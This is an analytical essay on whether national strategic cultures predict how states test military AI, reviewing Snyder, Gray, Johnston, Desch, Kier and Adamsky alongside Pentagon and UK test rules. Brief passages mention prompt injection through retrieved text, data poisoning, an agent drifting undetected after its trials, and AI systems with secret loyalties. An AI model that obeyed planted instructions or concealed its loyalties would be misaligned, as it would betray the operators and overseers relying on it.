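# National Strategic Cultures and the Testing of Military AI

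## What strategic culture means and what testing military AI involves

Strategic culture is a political community's lasting, shared beliefs about when and how to use force. It is unclear whether these beliefs, and the habits of command and risk that go with them, predict how a state will test its military AI. An army that practises mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and subordinates choose the means, may readily accept machines that also choose means. Or it may distrust them, because mission command depends on knowing the subordinate. Centralised command, in which superiors also prescribe the means, could likewise lead to either attitude. The tests may also owe little to tradition, since a war, a budget cut, a strong test office or a rule copied from an ally could each produce the same practice. Any cultural explanation has to account for the tests better than these alternatives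 do.

### Snyder's problem

The term "strategic culture" comes from an argument about nuclear war. In the 1970s American planners were working on "limited nuclear options", which assumed that both sides would show restraint in their choice of weapons and targets even if deterrence failed. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a report for the American research institute RAND, the political scientist Jack Snyder (1977) argued that such restraint ran against deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not show it. If an American president fired a small salvo as a signal, they might respond with an attack meant to destroy as many American weapons as possible.

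More broadly, Snyder was criticizing the way strategists then used game theory, which treated both sides as the same "generic strategist", a player without culture or preconceptions. Echevarria (2013), whose essay *Strategic Culture* is hostile to what later scholars made of the concept, grants that it was useful as a warning against this mirror-imaging. Snyder proposed the concept tentatively, with three caveats that also apply when it is extended to AI: the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, even deep beliefs can change slowly as technology changes, and the pressures of a crisis may outweigh doctrine.

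Snyder's definition of strategic culture includes "patterns of habitual behavior" along with ideas and emotional responses. Under this definition, a habit of thorough testing would be part of the culture that is supposed to explain it, making the explanation circular. Limiting the term to beliefs avoids this problem, though later theorists have proposed other solutions.

Organisational culture means the habits and beliefs of one service, ministry or agency, which may differ from the nation's. Declared culture is what a state says its principles are, and operative culture is the beliefs that guide its decisions. The gap between declared and operative culture can be hard to judge. In 2022 the Pentagon gave an office the job of overseeing its responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled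 three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The vacancies may mean that nobody in charge believed in the job, but they could also have more ordinary causes.

### Weapons that select and software that advises

The American definition of an autonomous weapon system, printed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. For example, once the crew switches it on, a ship's defensive gun can pick out and shoot down incoming missiles that arrive too fast for a person to choose among them. An older version of the Department of Defense directive permitted supervised defences of this type for bases and crewed platforms, provided that they did not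 select people as targets.

A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or assessments to a human who decides. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used one in the 2026 war with Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how the command's staff worked with Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

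The Congressional Research Service notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets. The software's sophistication does not matter, so an old gun running simple rules can count as autonomous, while a frontier language model that ranks targets for an officer does not. States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes people for using phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably, though some concern technical capacity and others policy.

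For both the gun and the adviser, testers need to know how often the machine picks wrongly. For the adviser, they also need to know how often the officer catches the mistake. The officer may miss it because people are prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice when other evidence should have led them to reject it.

### From requirement to monitoring

Test and evaluation consists of the trials and analysis used to determine whether a system works, how it fails and whether a force may field it. Published British and American rules make the usual order of stages reasonably clear, although in practice programmes repeat some stages and overlap others.

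Testing begins with a requirement: what the system must do, in what conditions, and how well. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. This tends not to work with machine learning, because the behaviour comes from the training data. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) therefore requires teams to show that the training algorithm and the data together meet the requirement's intent. Whoever drafts the requirement has considerable influence over the outcome, since testers cannot fail a system against a standard with no number in it. Teams can also agree waivers to their plans, and the ministry's cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state" and says that those who cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

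The next step is to check the data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. They never see the fourth, which has no items in common with the others, so it works like an exam whose questions the student has not seen. This set must be realistic for operations, include unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs. The programme manager is responsible for securing access to the contractor's data and models, and can therefore weaken the checks without cancelling any of them. If the contract omits this access, the testers cannot find out what data the model learned from.

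Then the builders test their own product, in simulation and on the range. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this stage. A programme manager who is short of time can cut back this testing. The department's manual requires a senior engineering official to approve the test strategy for one category of major programmes, so that official can hold it up. For other programmes on the oversight list, the official only advises whoever decides whether the programme moves on. Independent testers may not be involved yet. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that Pentagon test policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely leave out early tester involvement and repeated rounds of testing.

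In operational testing, ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions. The results can reverse the developers' ranking of systems. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that is right 95% of the time but whose errors its users struggle to correct. In service, it may do worse than a 90% algorithm with a better-matched crew. Testers' independence matters most at this stage. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that programme managers and builders may not disclose whether a system was tested properly.

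A military service can try to bypass the independent testers by choosing another purchasing route. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's test office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one fast route. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff of that office told auditors that the services could use the route to avoid certain tests. This is a concern raised by people whose office had just lost many of its staff, not a count of tests actually skipped.

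Legal review assesses whether the force could use the system lawfully. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct this review for new weapons. Lawyers can delay or stop a system, but they need the trial results to judge whether it can tell a soldier from a civilian. If an official classes targeting software as an office tool, it may never reach the lawyers. British rules call for legal advice "where necessary", so someone must decide when it is needed.

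Approval is separate from testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against criteria. They separate both from the decision to field a system, which weighs the evaluation against operational need, cost and schedule. Someone outside the test organisation usually makes that decision, so a commander or minister can field a system that tested badly or reject one that tested well. In Britain, the senior officer responsible for AI in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. American policy adds a senior review for some autonomous weapons but allows waivers, which Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the government to limit.

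Monitoring after fielding is the last stage of testing, and it can lead to new tests. American programmes must plan for changes in design or environment that require retesting, and the test organisations must help to detect drift in the data and support a return to an earlier version if performance drops. But the programme manager also writes the criteria that trigger a retest, and a unit that likes its equipment has little reason to report that something has changed. Outsiders can press for a retest only if they can read the earlier results. In August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the American test office had taken all its public reports off its website.

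### Why the evidence goes stale

Older weapons also surprised their testers, and Helmer and colleagues maintain that AI changes the purpose of testing very little but makes existing problems worse. How much worse depends on the system. A shell obeys the same physics on the range and on the battlefield, whereas a trained model's performance depends on how closely its inputs resemble its training data. A new season, camera or type of vehicle can change that resemblance.

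Enemies adapt to every weapon, but they can attack AI in new ways. They can corrupt the training data or craft inputs that cause the model to make errors. If the system searches for information as it works, they can also plant text that the model processes as an instruction, which checking the format of incoming data will not catch.

Updates are the third difficulty. A test result applies only to the version tested, and new training data or a new sensor may alter behaviour far from the part that engineers meant to improve. Some systems also change without an update. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices and found eight underlying assumptions, all of which are weakened by AI agents (software that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and often a memory). In one of their scenarios, an agent tracks nearby shipping from one watch to the next and begins to treat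 its own earlier guesses as observations. It no longer behaves as it did in the trials, but nothing prompts a retest because its version number has not changed.

As issued in December 2024, the American test manual excluded generative AI until test procedures for it matured, so it had no procedure for the kind of language model that Central Command was using in 2026.

### Three thousand trials

Suppose a force wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. It would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, because a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.999 to the power 3,000) of passing them all. In general, the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended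 the same rule in reverse to surgeons. If they had seen no complications in *n* patients, the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*.

At 100 trials a day, completing 3,000 trials without a failure takes 30 days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials, or 47 days. A system whose true failure rate is one in 3,000 uses, a third of the maximum allowed, still has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

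A hundred runs on one range in one afternoon share the same light and weather, so they are not fully independent, and testers learn less from them than from a hundred runs under varied conditions. Getting enough independent trials is harder still when a test involves human operators. Helmer and colleagues put the realistic number of participants for most systems in the tens at best. If fifty operators each complete one trial without a failure, the results support a claim of fewer than about 6 failures in 100, which is still far above 1 in 1,000.

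If the supplier ships a material update on day 29 of a 30-day run, the force may have to start again. If updates arrive every fortnight and each one forces a restart, the run never finishes. Britain has opened a purchasing lane for software and AI that takes three months, against an earlier average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). If trials had to fit inside it, a run restarted on day 29 would take up about two of the three months. Testers can save time by repeating only the trials that a change could plausibly affect, but then somebody has to decide which changes are material. The time lost to a restart is the same in every country, but that decision is a matter of judgment, and if national attitudes to risk influence any part of a test programme, this is a likely place.

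### Testing, constraining, trusting

A state can test a system, constrain its use or trust it without doing the others. Testing produces evidence about how the system behaves. A constraint limits what the system may do, whatever the evidence. The old American rule against letting human-supervised defensive weapons select people as targets would have applied even to a gun that made no errors. Trust is the readiness of commanders and operators to rely on the system. British rules call for training to "calibrate" this trust, so that users rely on the system as far as its performance warrants.

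A force under attack may trust a system it has barely tested. A cautious ministry may test a system for a year and then forbid its use near civilians. Someone who says that a country's culture makes it "careful with AI" could mean that it tests systems thoroughly, restricts their use, or is slow to trust them. The evidence for each is different: trial records and test budgets for testing, published rules and orders for restrictions, and surveys and observed behaviour for trust. A long list of restrictions does not show that anyone ran long trials, and officers who say in a survey that they trust a system may not know how many trials it passed.

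## How culture is supposed to shape military choices, and what critics say

Defenders of strategic culture usually explain in four steps how a country's past shapes its present military decisions. First, a community lives through a formative event, such as an invasion or a ruinous victory. Second, schools, staff colleges and doctrine pass on the lesson to people who were not there. Third, officials who grew up with the lesson take some options seriously and hardly notice others. Fourth, they choose from the options they take seriously.

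Colin Gray, the British-American strategist who defended the concept of strategic culture for about three decades, often used Britain as his example. According to Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, Britain was a maritime country that found itself fighting an enormous land campaign from 1914 to 1918. Afterwards, much of the public and many military experts held that Britain should never fight that way again, and writers exaggerated how maritime its earlier strategy had been. For most of the 1930s, British governments did not plan seriously to send a large army to France, but in 1939, with war close, they did.

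Each of the four steps can fail. An experience rarely carries only one lesson. The French and German armies fought the First World War on the same ground, yet by 1940 the French relied on prepared defences and the Germans attacked with massed tanks, so something besides the war determined the lesson each army drew. Transmission can also fail, because a ministry can rewrite a syllabus and an army can adopt an ally's doctrine. Gray points out that nearly all the leaders of 1939 to 1941 had survived the First World War. The next generation of leaders learned about war from a different one.

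The narrowing of options is the hardest step to observe, since an option that nobody raised leaves no trace in the minutes. In *Caveat Emptor* (2023), Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist and Gray's main opponent, suggests collecting the metaphors officials use, the historical analogies they draw (such as Munich and Vietnam), and the statements about cause and effect that everyone repeats or that are consistently missing. Even then, money or geography may have removed the option before culture had any effect, as when a state has no aircraft carriers because it is landlocked.

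Johnston lists several things that can come between a belief and the final choice: an organisation's standard procedures, opposition at home, a leader's personality, and the adversary's actions. If each of the four steps in the chain held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8 to the power 4). The 80% is invented, but the calculation illustrates how a country could have a strong tradition that predicts its behaviour rather badly.

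### Gray against Johnston

Johnston objected that Gray and other early writers counted both ideas and behaviour as culture, along with geography, technology and ideology. No behaviour could count against such a theory. If an army attacked, its culture could be called aggressive, and if it then dug in, the same culture could be called subtler than people had thought. Johnston wanted a definition that would let a researcher identify the culture first, without looking at the behaviour, and then test whether it explained the behaviour better than rival causes did.

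Gray replied that this is like a doctor treating body and mind as entirely separate. A German general has no uncultured self to serve as an experimental control. He always acts as someone raised and trained by a particular community, even when circumstances force him to fight in a way he dislikes. For Gray, culture is the context of a decision, both surrounding it and forming part of it. It explains why the continental role felt so alien to Britain, but not why Britain took it on. Gray thought scholars should ask what an observed act means, which he admitted was a more modest job than predicting the next one.

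He also conceded that early writers, himself included, could look "perilously tautological", that a country may have several strategic cultures, and that some of their content may be ideals that guide nobody. He allowed that it might even be desirable to keep the word "culture" for ideas and preferences and to call the behaviour "style". He had once assumed that a lasting culture must be a successful adaptation, since bad ones would have perished, but by 1999 he thought Russia's had probably contributed massively to the country's three collapses in the twentieth century.

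*Strategic cultures revisited* (Johnston, 1999) replied by insisting that the two of them agreed on a great deal, including that strategic cultures matter and are not mere by-products of power. But Johnston also seized on the concession about Britain. As *What is the context?* (Poore, 2003) reports his argument, if a state can act against its culture, then culture and action are separable, something else must explain the act, and only testing can identify what.

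Stuart Poore thinks Gray is inconsistent. Gray holds that everything strategic is cultural, yet he lists geography and technology as separate dimensions of strategy. He also writes that people in a hurry fall back on "cultural instinct", which implies that culture affects them more at some times than at others. Poore wants him to treat culture as "context all the way down", so that even terrain and weapons matter only through the meaning people give them. Poore accepts that this makes a tautology inevitable, and recommends close description of single cases instead of tests. He also criticizes Johnston, who accuses Gray of giving nations fixed essences. Poore argues that Johnston has to assume something similar to say which culture he is measuring.

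Gray's approach may suit an analyst trying to understand a foreign general's speech. But someone who asks whether tradition predicts how a state tests its AI needs Johnston's separation of culture from behavior, because without it no result could contradict the prediction. Gray himself called strategic culture a useful notion "provided one does not ask too much of it". His approach still has supporters. The National Institute for Public Policy, which Gray co-founded, reissued his 2006 study *Out of the Wilderness* in April 2026. A definition that Kuznar (2023) proposed in a report for the research company NSI still includes "patterned behaviors", much as Snyder's did.

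### The Ming emperors and the Mongols

Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (1995) is the most ambitious attempt at the kind of test he called for. It covers the Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644 and bordered the Mongols to the north. The usual view was that Confucian China disliked war and preferred building walls to launching campaigns. Johnston asked whether China had a consistent strategic culture and, if so, whether it influenced what the Ming did.

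To study the culture, he used the Seven Military Classics, a collection that includes Sunzi's *Art of War*. It was compiled in 1083 and became the basis of the military examinations, so it is a fair guide to what educated officers had read. To study the decisions, he used memorials, in which officials advised the throne on what to do about the Mongols. He mapped each text's claims about cause and effect (if we do this, the enemy will do that) and studied its symbolic language. He also worked out how the author ranked three kinds of strategy: attack, static defence, and accommodation through diplomacy, trade and gifts.

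Johnston argues that any such ranking rests on answers to three questions: how common conflict is in human affairs, whether one side's gain is always the other's loss, and how well violence works. Someone who answers "very common", "always" and "very well" should put attack first, static defence second and accommodation last. Johnston calls this outlook "parabellum", after the Latin maxim "if you want peace, prepare for war". Someone with the opposite answers should reverse the order, a ranking Johnston calls Confucian-Mencian, after the philosophers Confucius and Mencius.

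There could be a single strategic culture only if the classics agreed with one another, and it could have influenced decisions only if the memorials ranked the options the same way. Johnston found that the classics largely shared the parabellum ranking, along with a flexible rule of attacking when strong and waiting when weak. The memorials mostly followed this pattern too. Confucian language about virtue and restraint was common, but he concluded that it served to make decisions look legitimate. In the terms used here, the Ming had a Confucian declared culture and a parabellum operative one.

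A foreign observer who believed the declared version would have wrongly expected restraint. Anyone who infers a state's testing habits from its published AI principles could make the same mistake. Christopher Ford, writing for the National Bureau of Asian Research (2016), sees the old pattern in modern China, where Confucian language helps leaders present almost any use of force as defensive. Declared beliefs can still influence decisions, because a government that has to describe each attack as defence may hesitate over one that nobody could describe that way.

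The historian Joseph Esherick, who reviewed *Cultural Realism* for the Journal of Asian Studies, admired its rigour but expected few China specialists to accept it. He pointed to a footnote in which Johnston counted "active defense" as offensive, even though it included attacking Mongols who were already raiding inside Ming territory. If those attacks are counted as defensive, the Ming look less aggressive. Esherick also criticised Johnston's tendency to attribute advice to hold back to temporary weakness. If Chinese political preferences had kept the army weak, then culture did restrain the Ming, but at an earlier stage than the one Johnston examined.

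The classics can be read in more than one way. *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (2026) finds in them a strategy that is defensive overall but favors a surprise first strike with overwhelming force, followed by withdrawal once the enemy has been taught a lesson. This reading differs from the peaceful China of the older scholarship and does not quite match Johnston's. Because careful readers find different cultures in the same seven books, it is hard to treat the culture as something measured independently.

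Johnston's result, "attack when strong, wait when weak", is also what a realist, who thinks that states respond mainly to power and threat, would expect of any country, whatever its classics said. Johnston answers that this kind of realism is itself a learned culture. In support, he traces the pattern into the present, citing studies in which the People's Republic used violence in 72% of its foreign policy crises, compared with 27% for the Soviet Union and 18% for the United States. The figures suggest a readiness to use force but do not show where it came from. A new state with hostile neighbours might have behaved the same way without Sunzi.

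Johnston concluded that national strategic cultures may differ less than the people who study them suppose, which is awkward for both camps. By 2023 he saw elements of at least three strategic cultures in China alone: one hyper-militarist, one based on ordinary power politics, and one liberal internationalist. He advised against naming strategic cultures after countries.

### Does culture add anything to realism?

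Michael Desch made the realist case in his 1998 article *Culture Clash*. He argued that to replace realism, a cultural theory must predict outcomes better in cases where the two disagree. The new cultural studies tended instead to pick cases where realism predicted the same outcome, or where the threat was so mild that realism predicted very little. They also treated each culture as unique, which made a theory built for one country difficult to check in another. Desch accepted that culture could supplement realism in three ways. It might explain why states adapt late to a change in power, why some behave foolishly and suffer for it, and what states do when their circumstances leave several sensible options open.

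Gray replied that Desch had drawn a false contrast. All realists, he wrote in 2006, are "cultural creatures", whether they like it or not. On this view, American Cold War analysts who believed they had found universal laws of nuclear stability were thinking in a very American way. This seems fair as a remark about realists, but it does not answer Desch, because how well a theory has predicted events does not depend on where its author grew up.

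The end of the Cold War gave Gray a stronger example. Following the political scientist John Mueller, he noted that Soviet foreign policy changed radically in the late 1980s although American military capabilities had not. The cause was apparently a change in ideas rather than in the balance of forces. Realists can respond that the Soviet economy had been falling behind for years, so Moscow could no longer afford the rivalry. People still argue about the case because the new ideas and the shortage of money came at about the same time.

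Desch and Johnston made incompatible criticisms of the early cultural writers. Desch thought they had made clear predictions that events had largely discredited, whereas Johnston held that their theories were untestable. Each may have been right about different passages. Snyder's warning that Soviet leaders might not play by the rules of limited nuclear war was specific enough to test, but Gray's remark that "Russians have to be Russians" is too vague.

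Desch's last concession is the part of his article most useful for the testing of AI. The balance of power may push a state to acquire military AI, but it does little to determine whether a programme should run 300 trials or 3,000. By Desch's own reasoning, culture should have more influence on a decision like that than on a decision about war. But budgets, lobbying and schedules should also have more influence, which is a problem for the cultural theory.

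### The French army's conscripts

Elizabeth Kier accepted that culture mattered but thought most people had been looking at the wrong culture. Her book *Imagining War* (1997) compares French and British military doctrine between the world wars, and its best-known case is the French army's commitment to defence. In 1928 France cut compulsory service to one year for domestic political reasons. The left in particular feared that a long-serving professional army might turn against the republic. French officers were convinced that one-year conscripts could hold prepared positions but not carry out an offensive, so they saw a defensive doctrine as the only possible one.

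The law and the army's belief explain the outcome only when taken together. The law did not mention doctrine, and an army with different beliefs about what young men can learn in twelve months might have prepared the same recruits to attack. The belief belonged to the officer corps rather than the French nation, which makes it organisational culture in the sense used here. Kier was also arguing against a common assumption that armies always prefer the offensive because it brings them bigger budgets and more independence. The French army had these incentives but chose a defensive doctrine.

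Barry Posen had already explained the same doctrine without culture in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). He argued that France was weaker than Germany and needed Britain, and that a defensive posture gave allies time to arrive and share the burden of the war. His explanation is a serious rival to Kier's because it accounts for the same facts through geography and the balance of power. Kier's explanation better fits how the officers reasoned about their own troops, but Posen can answer that officers often give professional reasons for a policy their country's position would have forced on them anyway.

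Gray accepted that groups smaller than a nation, such as submariners, naval aviators and special forces, can have cultures of their own. He used American special forces to show how a larger organisation can hinder a smaller one. He thought that in the 1990s they had the equipment and the skill but served in armed forces that were "not friendly" to irregular troops. He attributed this to military and national culture together, whereas Kier's approach would require him to say how much each contributed.

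Her argument applies fairly directly to test programmes. Suppose a legislature halves the time available for trials. One test office may decide to rely on simulation, while another in the same country keeps the system on simpler tasks until more time is available. A researcher who compared only nations would miss this difference, or would describe the approach of whichever office happened to prevail as the national tradition.

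### Exotic enemies

Patrick Porter argues in *Military Orientalism* (2009) that Western observers have long described Eastern enemies as bound by ancient custom, and that these descriptions often reveal more about Western hopes and anxieties than about the enemy. Edwardian Britons who worried about national decline admired the Japanese for their supposed warrior spirit. Later writers described fighting in Afghanistan as timeless tribal warfare, even as the Taliban were adapting. The Taliban had banned television while in power, but as insurgents they made propaganda videos because they were effective. Porter sees culture as a stock of conflicting ideas from which people in a fight take what they need, so they can abandon a seemingly sacred rule within a year.

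If Johnston is right, an analyst who uses culture to predict an opponent's behavior may do worse than one who asks what a clever person in the opponent's position would do. He calls the error of exaggerating an opponent's differences "maximum difference imaging", the reverse of the mirror-imaging that worried Snyder. He finds it in American descriptions of the Chinese as masters of long-term strategy and deception, and in the common Chinese view of Americans as hegemonists and of themselves as naturally peaceful.

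Gray saw the danger of stereotyping but accepted the risk, writing that some stereotyping is unavoidable and can even be tolerably accurate. In the Second World War, many American soldiers expected the German army to be rigid. British soldiers, who had fought it in 1914–18 and again in 1940–41, correctly expected it to be flexible in its tactics. This is a good example, but it supports Porter at least as much as Gray, because the British were relying on their experience of fighting the German army rather than on a theory of the German character, as the Americans were.

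### Vagueness and change

Echevarria valued Snyder's original warning, but he objects that strategic culture, the concept that grew out of it, is hard to separate from political, military or organisational culture. It also has to be stable enough to predict something, although cultures are always changing. Some defenders agree that the concept is vague. Jeannie Johnson, who drew together a set of country studies on weapons of mass destruction in 2006, conceded that the field lacked a defined set of assumptions and rested mostly on an agreement to include culture as a variable.

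Gray argued that strategic culture evolves, but slowly. If it could change significantly within a decade, he wrote, then "culture" was probably too grand a word for it. Finland's case is hard to reconcile with this view. The country had stayed out of military alliances for more than seven decades, and neutrality seemed as deep a strategic belief as any in Europe. Within months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, public support for joining NATO rose from about 25% to over 75%. Either neutrality had never been part of Finnish strategic culture, or a strategic culture can change within months. A defender of Gray could say that the deeper belief was about surviving next to Russia, and that neutrality and NATO were both means to that end. This is plausible but easy to say afterwards, and nobody could have used it in 2021 to predict when opinion would shift.

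Alan Bloomfield tried to repair the theory in his 2012 article *Time to Move On*. He thought earlier models made cultures too coherent, as though everyone in a country believed the same things, and too continuous, as though those beliefs never changed. In his version, a state's strategic culture contains several competing subcultures. They disagree about who the country's friends and enemies are, and therefore about what its geography, its relative power and any new technology mean for it. Policy shifts when one subculture gains influence over another. A Finnish minority that had long favoured NATO would fit this model well.

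Bloomfield's version describes real countries better, but it is harder to refute because, with enough subcultures, any decision will match one of them. Analysts can use the model to predict decisions only if they can tell in advance which subculture will win. The obvious factors to look at are wars, elections and budgets, but these are the rival explanations that culture was supposed to improve on.

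### Three armies and the precision weapon

The closest precedent for studying how culture shapes military AI is probably *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), by the Israeli scholar Dima Adamsky. It compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to an earlier change in technology. From the 1970s, sensors, computers and guided weapons made it possible to find targets far behind the front and hit them with one or two shots.

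The Soviet General Staff theorised first. Around the turn of the 1980s, under Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, its officers described a "military-technical revolution" in which sensors and long-range weapons, linked in a "reconnaissance-strike complex", could do to an army what had previously taken nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did not yet have much of the equipment. The Americans built first, and went on building for about a decade without rethinking what war would be like. They did that only in the early 1990s. Israel was the first to use the weapons in combination, most famously in 1982, when it destroyed Syrian air-defence batteries in Lebanon with the help of drones, and it was the last of the three to produce a theory. ("First" needs some care here. The Americans had dropped laser-guided bombs on North Vietnamese bridges in 1972, so the claim can only be about the whole combination.)

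Adamsky explains the order by cognitive style, the habitual way people in a society organise information. He borrows a contrast from psychology and anthropology between holistic thinking, which attends to the whole field and the relations within it, and analytical thinking, which isolates an object and sorts it into a category. He argues that holistic thinkers are better placed to notice that a few scattered inventions add up to a new kind of war. Soviet officers had that habit, so they recognised the revolution in hardware that other countries had built. The more analytical Americans solved one engineering problem after another. Israeli officers prized improvisation and quick results and had little patience with theory. He adds that these are positions on a scale and that an individual from any culture can think either way.

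Much of this order can be explained without culture. The American weapons were meant for Soviet tank armies, so the Soviets had good reason to think hard about them. The Soviet Union also had a General Staff in which officers could make a career of forecasting future war, and the United States had no real equivalent. America's electronics industry largely explains why it built the weapons first. Israel had lost many aircraft to Arab missile batteries in 1973 and faced such batteries again in 1982, so it urgently needed anything that could destroy them. Even the late American theory was partly imitation, since the Pentagon office that promoted it had been reading the Soviet authors.

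Adamsky's defenders can say that need is not enough, since the Americans had every reason to understand their own weapons and still took a decade. They can also say that a General Staff devoted to military science is itself a product of Russian culture. That may be true, but it makes the General Staff part of the cultural explanation instead of a rival to it, which is just what Johnston complained about. With three countries and at least five possible causes (thinking style, threat, institutions, industry and war), the comparison cannot show which cause was responsible. Gray noted in 1999 that nearly all the writing on holistic and analytical strategic cultures concerned Americans and Russians, and asked for studies of others; the comparison adds Israel. A better test would be a country with the Soviet style of thinking but neither the threat nor the General Staff.

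Adamsky's argument concerns how armies speculate about a new technology, which is the first stage of innovation in a scheme he borrows. Armies then experiment with the technology and put it into use, and trials belong to these later stages. An army could be brilliant at imagining how AI will change war but careless about checking whether a given system works. The Soviet example gives some reason to treat these as separate abilities, since Soviet ideas were well ahead of Soviet equipment.

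### Farrell and Payne on AI

The most direct application of strategic culture to AI is *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, a fifteen-page chapter by Theo Farrell and Kenneth Payne in the *Routledge Handbook of Strategic Culture*. Farrell took the cultural side in the 1990s argument with Desch, and Payne writes on strategy and AI. They argue that organisational, national and international culture will all shape how armed forces develop and use AI. At the national level, they point to "early indicators" of differences between the United States, Russia and China. They expect that groups of states and communities of scientists may, over time, come to share an understanding of which uses of military AI are appropriate and effective. They also consider how AI could change the strategic cultures that adopt it.

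These suggestions are sensible and cautious. The chapter considers organisational culture, as Kier does, as well as national culture, as Gray does, and it allows for convergence, which a purely national theory would struggle to explain. But it is early work. Farrell and Payne write "as we enter the 2020s", and the AI they describe is good at finding patterns in large volumes of data, a "narrow, modular intelligence" that beats people in certain domains. That description was reasonable then, but it does not fit the language models that military staffs were using by 2026, which draft plans and carry out long tasks. The chapter is also not about testing. Its evidence concerns the development and use of AI, and a difference in what two armies buy or deploy does not show how either army checks that its systems work.

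The three levels also raise Johnston's worry about theories that no evidence could disprove. If American and Chinese practices differ, national culture can explain it. If they are alike, a shared international culture can explain it, and if two services in one country disagree, their organisations can. To make a testable prediction, someone would have to say beforehand which level should dominate, in which decision, and what result would prove them wrong.

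## What the theory predicts about AI, and what rival explanations predict

To meet Johnston's demand for a theory that evidence could contradict, a defender of strategic culture has to predict what an army's tests will look like. Three traditions seem relevant to AI. An army's tradition of command determines who decides how to achieve an objective. Its tolerance of error shows in how superiors treat someone who reports a mistake. Its tradition of delegation determines how much a superior delegates and how much proof of competence he wants first. These traditions need not go together. A navy, for example, can give its captains great freedom and still dismiss any captain who runs aground.

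The traditions yield predictions about five things that an outsider could, at least in principle, observe.

| What to look for | What culture predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Are testers independent of developers? | Armies that tolerate reported errors give testers their own chief and budget. Armies that punish errors keep testers under the officials who run the programme. | Independence varies with the type of contract inside one country. |
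| Who may waive a test? | Under centralised command, only the top. Under mission command, officials close to the programme. | The right to waive moves up or down with each war or budget. |
| How much autonomy do officials approve? | Armies that delegate widely to people set wider limits for machines. | Armies with opposite habits of delegation approve similar limits. |
| Do failures go on record? | Yes, where reporting a mistake carries no penalty. | Failures appear only when an outside auditor demands them. |
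| Do the rules survive a change of government? | Yes, because the officers who apply them share the belief behind them. | A new minister scraps them and the services adapt within months. |

The most useful prediction is probably that a rule will survive a change of government. The theory predicts this because strategic culture is supposed to last, while several of the rival explanations give no reason to expect it. The prediction about autonomy is the weakest, because a habit of delegating to people may not extend to machines.

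A test office's own habits may predict its work better than national traditions do. Kuznar cites a 2008 review by the political scientist Christopher Twomey, who found the research on competing organisational cultures within a state more consistent and better supported than the research on national culture and grand strategy. The organisational research dealt with choices such as which weapons to use, and test rules resemble those choices more than they resemble grand strategy.

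### Two opposite predictions for centralised armies

If an army's leaders prescribe everything from headquarters because they distrust their officers, AI could let them rely on those officers less. Horowitz (2026), a former Pentagon official, gives the example of a fighter squadron in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article mainly about nuclear weapons. To use a squadron today, a ruler must put armed pilots in the air, and they could turn on him. With remotely piloted or autonomous aircraft, a few loyalists could run a larger force from a command post that the ruler controls. By this reasoning, armies centralised for this reason should welcome AI and approve a good deal of autonomy.

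The same leaders might just as well refuse it. A ruler who wants every decision made at the top has no obvious reason to let a machine make one at the front, where nobody can supervise it. Horowitz mentions this reluctance but expects distrust of people to eventually outweigh it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI forces could obey a single leader, but also that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A leader who suspects his colonels of disloyalty would therefore still have to worry about it if he replaced them with AI. Both attitudes can exist in one country. Lim's *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) describes an official army newspaper that insists on human commanders while the leadership purges them and invests in AI.

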